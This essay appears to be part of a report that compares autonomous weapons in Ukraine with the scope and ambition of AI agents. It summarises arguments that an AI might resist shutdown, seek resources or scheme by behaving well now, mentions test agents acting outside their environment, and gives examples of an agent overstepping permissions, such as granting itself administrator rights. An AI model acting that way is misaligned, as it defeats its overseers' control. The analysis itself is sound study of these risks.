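Reports of Ukrainian weapons that find and attack targets on their own rest on weaker evidence, mostly claims by people with a stake in the technology. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told *New Scientist* about a test around mid-2024 in which ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut with their "Terminator mode" switched on. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that they cut their link, searched for targets and attacked without anyone approving the strikes. An earlier item in Small Wars Journal (2026) says they were instructed to destroy everything they encountered.

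If that is accurate, the quadcopters had the broadest target class in the table, and the crews had given them no way to tell a soldier from a resident or a medic. How far and how long they could roam is not public.

The evidence that the drones killed anyone is indirect. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that crews later sent piloted drones over the area and concluded that the losses included "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Something else could have killed the soldiers, since the front line is under constant fire. McAuliffe adds that the drones were reportedly preprogrammed, which raises doubts about whether they selected the targets independently. Kyiv hasn't confirmed the test. Kokhanovskyy also benefits from a reputation for weapons that work alone, because he wants Ukraine to relax its rules and is building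 a 64-drone interceptor battery.

The Crimean case has better backing, because a former minister described it. Fedorov, by then a former defence minister, said in a July 2026 interview that in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea, Ukraine had tested a drone that chooses targets with no radio connection to a pilot. Lucorg's *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, which reposts the interview, reports that the drone was not in mass production. Fedorov gave no date, target type or area. He also named this weapon among the technologies he might work on in the private sector, so he was not wholly disinterested either.

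Both cases seem hard to reconcile with Ukraine's rules, though published accounts of those rules differ. The August article in Small Wars Journal describes a ban on using AI in the final stage of interception, which, taken literally, would forbid the lock-on modules that the defence ministry tests and counts. McAuliffe describes a requirement that people verify targets in that stage, which ordinary lock-on drones can meet. Under her version, a drone without a radio link can comply only if someone has verified its target before launch. Fedorov's drone chooses its targets after launch, so either the rule has an exception for tests or Ukraine broke it.

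Russia's declared position allows more autonomy. McAuliffe writes that Russian officials accept limits on target types and accept that people should be able to alter or deactivate a weapon, but don't insist that a person verify each target. The Molniya without an antenna is hard to reconcile even with that position, since nobody could deactivate it in flight.

### Guns, interceptors and the Middle East

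Fedorov also announced that more than ten units on the busiest parts of the front were using an AI gun turret that detects and shoots down drones, including those that resist jamming. RazomUA reports that the turret works in a "semi-autonomous mode". Under the American definitions, that would mean an operator selects each target, but a minister may use the phrase loosely for a gun that fires unless somebody stops it, so the entry for selection is unknown.

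Even in the freer of its possible modes, the turret would raise fewer concerns than the V2U because it can't travel and it fires at uncrewed aircraft. Its shots can still hit people beyond the target, and it may mistake a friendly drone for an enemy one. Kokhanovskyy's planned battery would need a human only at the last step, so it counts as an approval weapon as long as that step remains.

The Ukrainian drone Saker Scout often appears in lists of autonomous weapons. The Carnegie Endowment names it and the Kargu-2 among systems that reports suggest may already be in use with some autonomous capabilities. That sentence doesn't specify a mode, target class or area, so it isn't enough evidence for a row in the table.

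Reports on the Middle East mostly concern software that proposes targets. Besides Habsora, known in English as the Gospel, Israel reportedly uses a system called Lavender to rank targets for human approval. The Israeli military rejects this description and calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence. On the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, the August article in Small Wars Journal says that under American concepts of operation, AI may help detect, identify or prioritise targets, while a human decides whether to attack.

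That statement describes policy, not how any particular American drone found its target. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) mentions reports that link military AI in Iran and Gaza to serious harm to civilians. It treats those reports separately from its claim about autonomous weapons, for which it uses Ukraine as the example. A targeting error of this sort would be a problem with the quality of human approval, which can be poor even when every weapon flies to a fixed point.

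### How common is unsupervised selection?

Nobody has a reliable count of drones with AI functions, but McAuliffe estimates from published reports that they make up only a small percentage of the millions that both sides have launched. Her figure includes drones that only hold a lock on a target, so those that choose their own targets must be a smaller share. There are two competing readings of the evidence, which depend partly on whether one looks at what weapons can do, how crews usually fly them, or single reports of weapons operating more freely.

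| Weapon | What it can do | Usual mode | Freer use reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2 | Fly manually or autonomously | Not known | Libya, 2020, with no strike described |
| Ukrainian lock-on drones | Follow a target after losing the link | The pilot picks the target | Possibly the September 2026 tests |
| Lancet | Recognise equipment and aim at weak points | Operator lock-on, probably | Not known |
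| Geran with seeker | Steer itself in the final phase | The operator picks the target | Not known |
| V2U | Find and strike with no operator | Not known, but later variants allow no control in flight | Combat use since early 2025 |
| Molniya | With an added computer, pick a trained type of object | Flown with a control antenna | Zaporizhzhia, since May 2026 |
| Ukrainian test drones | Hunt without a link, according to their backers | None in mass production | Near Bakhmut, 2024; Crimea, undated |

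The argument that nearly all use remains bounded rests mainly on the usual mode, in which operators choose the targets and the software only covers the last few hundred metres, where jamming is worst. In June 2026 the minister Fedorov described cheap drones that search for targets and destroy them as "the next step", according to dev.ua's *Fedorov* (2026). He had reason to boast, so he probably would not have called them the next step if they were already common. One expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects operators to remain necessary in the medium term, and warned that a drone sent 200 km on its own could go wrong on the way and threaten friendly troops or civilians.

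The strongest support for this reading comes from activists who would gain from a more alarming answer. In November 2026 they told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently had been used in select instances but not widely deployed (WFTV, 2026).

Those who believe that class-based hunting has begun point to the last column of the table. The Molniya code and the V2U's lack of a control link are physical evidence, and Fedorov's statement is an admission from the Ukrainian side. One expert in the UNN article makes a stronger claim, that AI is used for target selection and recognition in practically every published video of Ukrainian drones hitting Russian supply vehicles at long range. If he is right, selection by software is already routine. But viewers can't tell from a box drawn around a lorry whether the software chose the lorry or only marked it for a pilot, who may have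 confirmed it seconds earlier.

Both readings can be true, because a tiny share of a very large number of launches can still be a lot of attacks. Suppose the two armies launch three million drones in a year, 5% have AI guidance, and 1% of those choose their own targets. No person would have picked the target in 1,500 attacks, though the other 99.95% of launches would fit the cautious reading. These percentages are invented, and nobody has published real ones.

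Counts of self-targeting drones are also biased, because a drone that works destroys its computer and investigators learn most from the ones that fail to explode. If 200 such drones fly, 20 fail to explode and investigators recover half of those, only ten leave readable evidence, or fewer if the developers encrypt the software. There is also no operator's video or log to check. Investigators would overstate the number if they counted every drone that has a cheap computer and sends no radio signal as autonomous. A missing antenna does not prove that a drone picks its own targets, since older drones also flew without a pilot to coordinates stored before launch.

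The evidence is good enough to say that weapons in Ukraine have begun to search for targets by class. Captured hardware supports this for Russian weapons, and a former minister has said it of Ukrainian ones. Such attacks are probably still a small minority, but this is less certain because it rests on estimates not backed by counts and on people's impressions of what is normal.

### Which limits have loosened most

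Of the dimensions, the ability to abort has weakened most. Four of the nine weapons had no link to an operator in the reported mode. Ordinary lock-on drones also carry on without their pilots once jamming cuts the link, and this has happened in far more attacks than any change in who picks the target. The trend isn't universal, because Russia has used fibre-optic drones, whose link survives jamming, on a large scale. Since SpaceX cut off their unauthorised Starlink terminals in February 2026, Russian units have also relied more on mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay each other's signals.

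Target selection was the second dimension to loosen, largely because an army that flies drones without a link must either accept fixed targets or let the software choose. Flying without a link also protects pilots, who have become prime targets. Cheap hardware makes it easier to let the software choose. The Jetson Orin, which retails from $249, can run software that recognises one class of object.

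Target class has not consistently widened or narrowed across these weapons. The Zaporizhzhia drones searched for one type of object, while the Terminator quadcopters reportedly attacked anything. The Lancet can now recognise more types of equipment, which probably helps its operators more than it widens what they attack.

Limits on search area appear to have loosened least among the dimensions with substantial evidence. The lock-on drones act alone over about 500 m, and the Molniya was sent to one petrol station. Crews have practical reasons to keep the search area small. A small drone has little battery for searching, and an operator who knows roughly where a target is can guide the drone there and leave it only the last part of the search. But the areas that the V2U and the Crimean drone searched are unknown, and either could change this ranking. No public report on any of the nine weapons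 describes a software boundary that would stop it from searching further.

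## How the dimensions compare with the scope and ambition of AI agents

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal set by a person or another program. The model is usually a large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text and can write prose and code. Developers connect it to tools, which are functions it can call to search the web, edit a file, send an email or run a program. An agent with an email tool can send an email itself, whereas a chatbot can only draft one for the user to send. People who deploy agents therefore face much the same questions as a weapon's crew about what the system may act on, for how long, and whether anyone can stop it.

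The word "agent" has no standard definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, note that researchers may use it for a system that calls a tool, one that pursues an objective through many steps, or one that adapts its behaviour over time. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses the model's control over its own process and tools. Official definitions of autonomous weapons mostly agree that the decisive step is selecting a target without human intervention. No single step is decisive in every task an agent performs, which is probably one reason researchers describe agents on several scales at once.

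Words such as "choose" and "pursue" are shorthand for computation here. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses such words with the same caution because they can wrongly suggest that software has humanlike intentions.

### The scales researchers use

In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), Chan, Salganik and colleagues gave an early list of four characteristics that tend to make a system more agentic, though they declined to define an agent. Underspecification is how far the system can reach a goal without being told how. Directness of impact is how far its actions affect the world without a person in between. Goal-directedness is how far it behaves as if it were designed to achieve a measurable objective. Long-term planning is how far its decisions depend on one another over a long period. For a literature review, a search engine leaves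 its user to find, read and summarise the papers, while a more agentic system would need only the topic.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science and draws four dimensions from them, each with levels from 0 to 5.

| Dimension | Definition | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Capacity to act without external direction or control | Acts only as its user dictates | Performs every task without oversight |
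| Efficacy | Ability to perceive and change its environment | Observes only | Controls a physical environment |
| Goal complexity | How complex a goal it can form or pursue | One goal, pursued directly | Generates its own goals without limit |
| Generality | Range of roles and tasks it handles well | One task, such as a single game | All human cognitive tasks |

They keep the four scores separate, as an "agentic profile".

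| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, as a chatbot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The test for comparing weapons without a total score also works for these AI systems. On every dimension, Claude with tools scores at least as high as ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo, and the Waymo car scores at least as high as AlphaGo. The test doesn't rank the other three pairs. For example, the Waymo car is more autonomous than Claude and has more effect on the physical world, but it can only drive.

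The efficacy score combines how much an agent can change with how consequential its environment is. An agent with complete control of a simulated world and a robot that can make only small changes to the physical world both score 3, but a regulator would want to distinguish them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call these levels heuristics and suggest that speed, scale and reversibility could refine them.

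*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator who directs the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 the user is a collaborator who shares the planning, at level 3 a consultant who gives feedback on the agent's plans, and at level 4 an approver who signs off consequential actions. At level 5 the user is an observer who can read the agent's logs but whose only control is an emergency off-switch.

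The ladder resembles Sharkey's for weapons, but it covers a whole piece of work rather than one attack. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which in practice depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. They treat autonomy as a design decision, so a very capable agent may still have to ask before every step. This agrees with the finding that the same drone can be bounded on one flight and open-ended on the next. Their proposed "autonomy certificate" would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with particular tools in a particular environment, and the developer would have to renew it if the tools or environment changed.

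Work published in 2026 has mostly built on these two frameworks. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, keep the five levels of autonomy and add five levels of agency. At the lowest level of agency, an agent reasons about text it is given. The higher levels add, in order, safe local tools, read-only access to outside sources, changes that are easy to reverse, and changes that are hard to reverse, such as payments. They argue that more autonomy leaves people fewer chances to correct errors, so designers should allow a highly autonomous agent less agency. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) applies a similar idea inside a large company, where reviewers consider an agent's capability level when deciding how much autonomy to allow it, but that level doesn't determine their decision.

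Staufer and colleagues combined the earlier frameworks into four entry criteria and documented 30 agents that met them at the end of 2025. Lassiter and Bent use five dimensions and add two that the others mostly leave out, learning and temporal coherence (the ability to keep memory, context and intent consistent over time).

### Scope and ambition

These frameworks mostly describe an agent's scope, meaning the tools and permissions it has, how long it may run and the domains it works in. Ambition is separate, and covers how large a change the agent seeks, over what period, and whether any result counts as enough.

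An agent with a simple goal can be more ambitious than one with a complex goal. An agent that plans a wedding has to coordinate caterers, trains and a seating plan, but the result is one day for a hundred guests. An agent told to get as many people as possible to visit a website has a goal that can be stated in one line but has no end point. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention the length of a goal's shortest description as one possible measure of complexity, and by that measure the website goal is the simpler of the two. In the agent index, an agent meets the criterion for goal complexity if it can reliably make three tool calls in a row and work from a high-level request. That is a low bar, and it doesn't measure the size of the change the agent seeks.

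Writers on the risks of very capable AI discuss ambition most clearly. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes a "genie", which carries out one command and then waits for the next, from a "sovereign", which has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad and possibly very long-range objectives. A mission-bounded weapon resembles a genie and an open-ended one resembles a sovereign, although a genie given a sweeping enough command would behave much like a sovereign until it finished.

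Bostrom also explains why it is hard to define "enough". A designer might tell a machine to make one million paperclips and expect it to stop there. But if the machine tries to make success as certain as possible, it can never be completely sure that it has counted correctly, so it always has a reason to check again and to acquire more resources for checking. Telling it to stop at 95% confidence would limit the result it seeks but not the means it uses, so it could still choose a vast and destructive plan that exceeds 95%.

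The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) focuses on the period a system's goals cover. It separates goals about the "episode", roughly the span over which training rewards a model's behaviour, from goals about what happens afterwards. A system whose goals extend beyond the episode has much more to gain from keeping its influence and preventing changes to itself, so it may behave well now in order to pursue those goals later. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith considers controls on a system's objectives separately from controls on its capabilities and circumstances, which is close to the division between ambition and scope.

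These arguments concern systems more capable and more single-minded than most agents in use. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) starts from Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, that decision-makers have limited time, information and computing power. On this account, an agent can't compute the best plan, so it settles for one that appears adequate, and deciding when to stop is part of managing its budget. Such an agent usually stops because it has done enough or because its budget has run out. Only the first reason limits its ambition, because an agent that ran out of budget would resume if given more.

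Ambition can also be almost unlimited while scope is narrow. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes open-ended environments as those with no fixed end state, task horizon or final objective, and reports experiments with agents that generate their own goals within them. It notes that absolute open-endedness doesn't exist, because an agent's software and standing instructions always constrain it, even if the instruction is to "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment". An agent that follows this instruction inside a closed simulation has about as much ambition as its designers could give it, but it can't affect anyone outside.

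| | Modest ambition | Large ambition |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | An agent with one mailbox, told to sort today's post | An agent with one mailbox and an hour, told to swing a town's election |
| Wide scope | An agent with control of every computer in a company, told to install one update | The same agent, told to make the company as profitable as it can |

The two mailbox agents would fall in the same class if they were sorted by permissions. The second is more dangerous because of what it is trying to do, even though it may well fail.

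### The dimensions side by side

| Weapon | Closest counterpart in an agent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Target selection | Choice of subgoals | An agent makes many such choices, most of them harmless |
| Class breadth | Generality | Generality concerns what an agent does well, and breadth concerns what a weapon will strike |
| Geographic box | Permissions and sandboxing | One account can reach people anywhere |
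| Loiter time | Running time | Published figures for task length often measure how long a person would need |
| Abort | Interruption or shutdown | An agent may already have changed many things |
| Retasking | Changing its own plan | Agents change plans constantly in ordinary work |

Of the dimensions, target selection most closely matches the scope and ambition of AI agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe how planning software divides a complex goal into a broad aim, intermediate subgoals and specific actions. A weapon in a class attack determines only the specific action, by finding the individual tank. An agent told to cut a company's computing bill by 20% also chooses the subgoals, because it decides whether to close unused servers, delete old files or move to a cheaper supplier. This puts it closer to a weapon that selects its own kinds of target, which is the far end of the target-selection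 dimension. Armies are not known to have reached that end, but agents reach it every day, mostly with trivial consequences.

Human approval can become a formality in both fields. Feng and colleagues list this "rubber stamping" as an open problem for agents whose users approve only consequential actions, and they add that an agent can't always tell which of its actions are consequential. A weapon operator who has accepted forty suggested targets in a row may also be rubber stamping, but knows that each approval authorized an attack.

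Class breadth corresponds less closely to generality. The Waymo car's generality score of 2 means that it can handle the tasks involved in driving, and doesn't describe what the car might hit. Users generally want an agent to be more general, but breadth beyond the intended targets is a defect in a weapon.

An agent's tools are a better guide to what it can affect. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from Britain's AI Security Institute, examined 177,436 publicly available agent tools and distinguished narrow ones, such as a tool that only transfers a cryptocurrency, from general ones, such as a tool that controls a computer's mouse. The cryptocurrency tool resembles a target profile for one type of radar, while the mouse tool can act on anything on the screen. Tools that change something, rather than just read or analyse it, grew from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February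 2026, mainly because of general-purpose tools. Stein estimated use from downloads, so the figures show which tools developers installed but not what their agents did with them.

An agent's box consists of permissions, which determine the files, accounts and services it may use, and sometimes a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Singapore's 2026 framework for agents asks organisations to limit access to tools and data and to control access to "whitelisted" services, according to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new model AI governance framework for agentic AI*. A whitelist forbids everything that is not on it, which is safer than a target profile with exceptions, where anything that fits the profile is allowed unless an exception rules it out. Staufer and colleagues found a documented sandbox for only 9 of their 30 agents, although others may have sandboxes that their makers haven't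 described.

Software boundaries can also fail. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing acted outside their assigned test environment, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

Even a boundary that holds may confine an AI agent very little. A drone restricted to a box of 25 square km can encounter only what is already there or drives in, whereas an agent restricted to a single email account can write to anyone with an email address. Analysts therefore learn more from asking whom and what each permission lets an agent reach than from counting permissions.

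### Running time and task length

The best-known figures for how long agents work come from METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. It is therefore different from a loiter time, though the two are easy to confuse. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, and a correction in March reduced the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but METR warned that its current tasks can't measure reliably beyond 16 hours.

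None of these figures measures how long a model ran. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) makes this point about METR's work and reports running times for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Half of the agent's turns, the periods of work between one stop and the next, lasted less than about 45 seconds. The length of the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat. Part of the gap between these times and METR's figures arises because METR's models work without interruption, while Claude Code stops to ask questions and its users interrupt it.

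A weapon's loiter time corresponds to an agent's running time, but running time is a weak guide to what an agent may do. An agent that takes one action every two seconds takes 1,350 in 45 minutes. A cap on actions, like a cap on engagements, would limit the agent more directly. The cap also has to distinguish between kinds of action. Safin and Balta describe an "autonomous monitor" that continuously scans new legislation and posts summaries to an internal page. It might run for years, but it is closer to a surveillance drone without a warhead than to a mine, because it can only read outside sources.

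Long running times do share one danger with long searches: an agent's user loses track of what the agent has already done, much as a weapon's user loses track of what is in the search area. Feng and colleagues warn that simple errors can compound over many steps when nobody intervenes. If each step has a 1% chance of an uncorrected error, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is about 10% in a task of 10 steps and about 87% in a task of 200.

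### Stopping an agent or changing its plan

Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four others had none documented, even though they could run unsupervised. On some business platforms, users could only stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. They are in the same position as an operator whose only abort command cancels all of a swarm's attacks, including those on lawful targets.

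People also intervene differently as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. The data fit that interpretation, but they don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments. A programmer also has far longer to react than the operator of a diving drone, who may have two seconds.

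A crew that aborts a drone before impact usually prevents all the harm, but a user who stops an AI agent halfway through moving a thousand customer records may leave 400 of them in the wrong place. Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who approved it. For example, a manager's approval doesn't make a payment easier to recover. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of its agents' actions on its public service were irreversible, but Claude classified the actions one at a time, without seeing what customers' systems did next.

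Bostrom argues that, for almost any goal, a machine that understands its situation has some reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't finish the work afterwards. A Harpy has no model of its own shutdown and can't act to prevent it. Designers of an ambitious agent may have to consider whether it will try to prevent its own shutdown, a problem that doesn't arise with present weapons.

It is unusual for a drone to change its own task, but an AI agent that never changed its plan would be nearly useless. At level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, an agent that meets an obstacle keeps trying other solutions or finds a way round it. As with weapons, the test is whether the change permits an action that nobody authorised.

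| What the agent does when its user's preferred meeting room is taken | Result |
|---|---|
| Books a similar room on the same floor | Rerouting |
| Books the second room on the user's list | A planned alternative |
| Cancels a colleague's booking | Self-retasking |
| Gives itself administrator rights to see every booking | Self-retasking, and a wider scope |

The third row is hard to police because the booking system may let any employee cancel any meeting, so an agent could cancel one against its user's intent without exceeding its permissions. A weapon's authorised targets are usually written down, while users leave most of the limits on their requests to agents unstated. Lassiter and Bent cite a study in which people hesitated to give agents instructions because they couldn't tell how far the agents would go.

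An AI agent can help by asking for clarification. Anthropic reports that Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A weapon that circles and reports each target match before diving does something similar, but if it is jammed, it can't wait for a reply the way a programming agent usually can.

### Where the comparison fails

Scope and ambition tend to be easy to confuse in weapons, because even a weapon with a very wide scope usually has a modest aim. A Harpy may search a whole district for hours, but its only aim is to hit one radar, destroying itself in the process. Any plan to defeat the enemy's air defences belongs to the people who launched it. An AI agent can have a narrow scope and an ambitious aim. An agent with ten minutes and a web browser might be asked to end a company's dependence on its largest supplier. On the grid used to separate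 weapons, this agent would count as tightly bounded in time, but the grid has no dimension for the ambition of its task. Asking who set the mission's purpose doesn't fill the gap, since a person set it for both the Harpy and the agent.

A drone has physical limits such as its battery, while an agent's limits are mostly software, and some are only instructions. An instruction such as "never touch the live database" works only if the model follows it, so it is closer to an order to a soldier than to a timer in a warhead. Withholding the database password is a stronger limit. Disconnecting the machine from every network comes closest to a physical limit, but it also removes most of what makes agents useful. Unlike a loitering munition, an agent can also run in several countries at once if its operator pays for the copies.

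"Autonomy" means different things in the two fields. Chan and colleagues count factory robots as autonomous but say they lack agency, because they run for long periods without an operator but do only what their makers intended. In the standard AI textbook, which Chan and colleagues quote, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of what it perceives and learns. By that standard, a Harpy that recognises radars from a stored list is barely autonomous, though it is plainly an autonomous weapon. A reader who applies one field's autonomy level in the other could badly misjudge a system.

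An agent's ambition is also harder to inspect than a weapon's aim. Investigators who recovered the Molniya drones in Zaporizhzhia could read the list of objects the software would attack. An agent's instructions are just as readable, but its behaviour also depends on billions of numbers set in training, which nobody can read as a list. Given the same instruction, one model might stop after a reasonable attempt and another only when its budget ran out. Logs of past tasks are therefore better evidence of ambition than the wording of the request, although an agent may never have faced a task that would reveal how far it would go.

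### An agent that plans strikes for bounded drones

Suppose the commander who ordered drones to stop supplies reaching the northern front this month gives that aim to an AI agent instead. The agent uses surveillance video, intercepted messages and maps to decide what to strike and in what order, then sends each target to a drone. Each drone is tightly bounded. It carries one warhead, flies to one object, can't search for another and ditches if the object is gone.

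| Dimension | One drone | The agent's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Target selection | None: it receives its target | Picks the kinds of object and the individual ones |
| Class breadth | One object | Lorries, bridges, depots and anything else that helps supplies move |
| Area | One spot | The front and every road behind it |
| Time | 20 minutes of flight | A month |
| Abort | Until 10 seconds before impact | At any time, but only for strikes not yet made |
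| Retasking | None | Rewrites the target list every hour |

Judging the drones on their own is misleading because they look harmless without the agent. If nobody reviews the agent's choices, no human operator has selected the targets, so the drones no longer count as semi-autonomous under the American definitions, even though their hardware and code are unchanged. The agent and drones together select and engage targets without human intervention, so the combination is an autonomous weapon system. The words "operating together" in the UN characterisation support treating them as one system, as does the CSIS proposal to treat a whole kill chain as one weapon.

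The same agent can also be classified differently on the scales for AI agents without any change to its software. If staff officers read its suggestions and issue the orders, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would classify its environment as mediated, because people stand between it and the physical world. If it is connected directly to the drones, its environment becomes physical. On Safin and Balta's ladder, adding a target to a queue that people can edit is reversible, while launching a drone is reversible only until the link fails.

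Adding human approval is the obvious remedy, but its effectiveness depends heavily on how many strikes the agent proposes. If it proposes 60 a day and an officer needs 20 minutes to check each one, three officers can check them all in under seven hours each. If it proposes 600, three officers working eight-hour shifts have less than two and a half minutes for each strike. The commander can prevent this by capping proposals at the number the staff can examine.

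Careful checks of each strike would still miss the combined effect of several. Suppose a town has five bridges, all of which carry military supplies. An officer might reasonably approve the destruction of any one of them, because ambulances can use the other four. If different officers approve all five on different days, the town is cut off from its hospital, although nobody decided to do that. The result came from the agent's plan, in which it chose bridges over depots and set the order of the strikes. A person therefore has to review the whole plan as well as each strike.

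The plan also has no end point. Suppose each strike removes 5% of the remaining supply traffic and the enemy repairs nothing. After n strikes, the share still moving is 0.95^n. Traffic falls below a tenth of its original level after 45 strikes and below a hundredth after 90, but it never reaches zero, so an agent told to stop supplies can always justify another strike. An order to "cut supplies by 90% and then report" would be complete after 45 strikes.

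Bostrom's objection to thresholds applies to this order too. An agent could reach 90% by hitting 45 lorries, or by breaching one dam and flooding the valley the road runs through. Humanitarian law gives dams special protection, but the order doesn't mention them. To bound the agent, the commander would have to list the permitted kinds of target and the permitted roads, and add a daily limit and an end date to the threshold. People place most of these limits on weapons, and here the commander would place them on the software that directs the weapons.

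Staff officers at a headquarters have always received a broad aim, chosen among kinds of target and passed narrow orders to pilots, and nobody calls the staff an open-ended weapon. They differ from an AI agent in that each person in NATO's targeting procedure can object and is answerable for what they approve. An agent that performs all of these stages in a minute removes the points at which someone might have noticed the fifth bridge.

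The open-ended part is therefore the middle layer, between the commander's aim and the drone's flight. Human approval takes the system out of the weapon definitions but may leave that layer open-ended. On Sari's account, the agent counts as decision support if an officer actually examines every strike. A treaty that limited only autonomous weapons would then not cover it, even while the agent kept choosing what kinds of target to attack across a whole front for a month.
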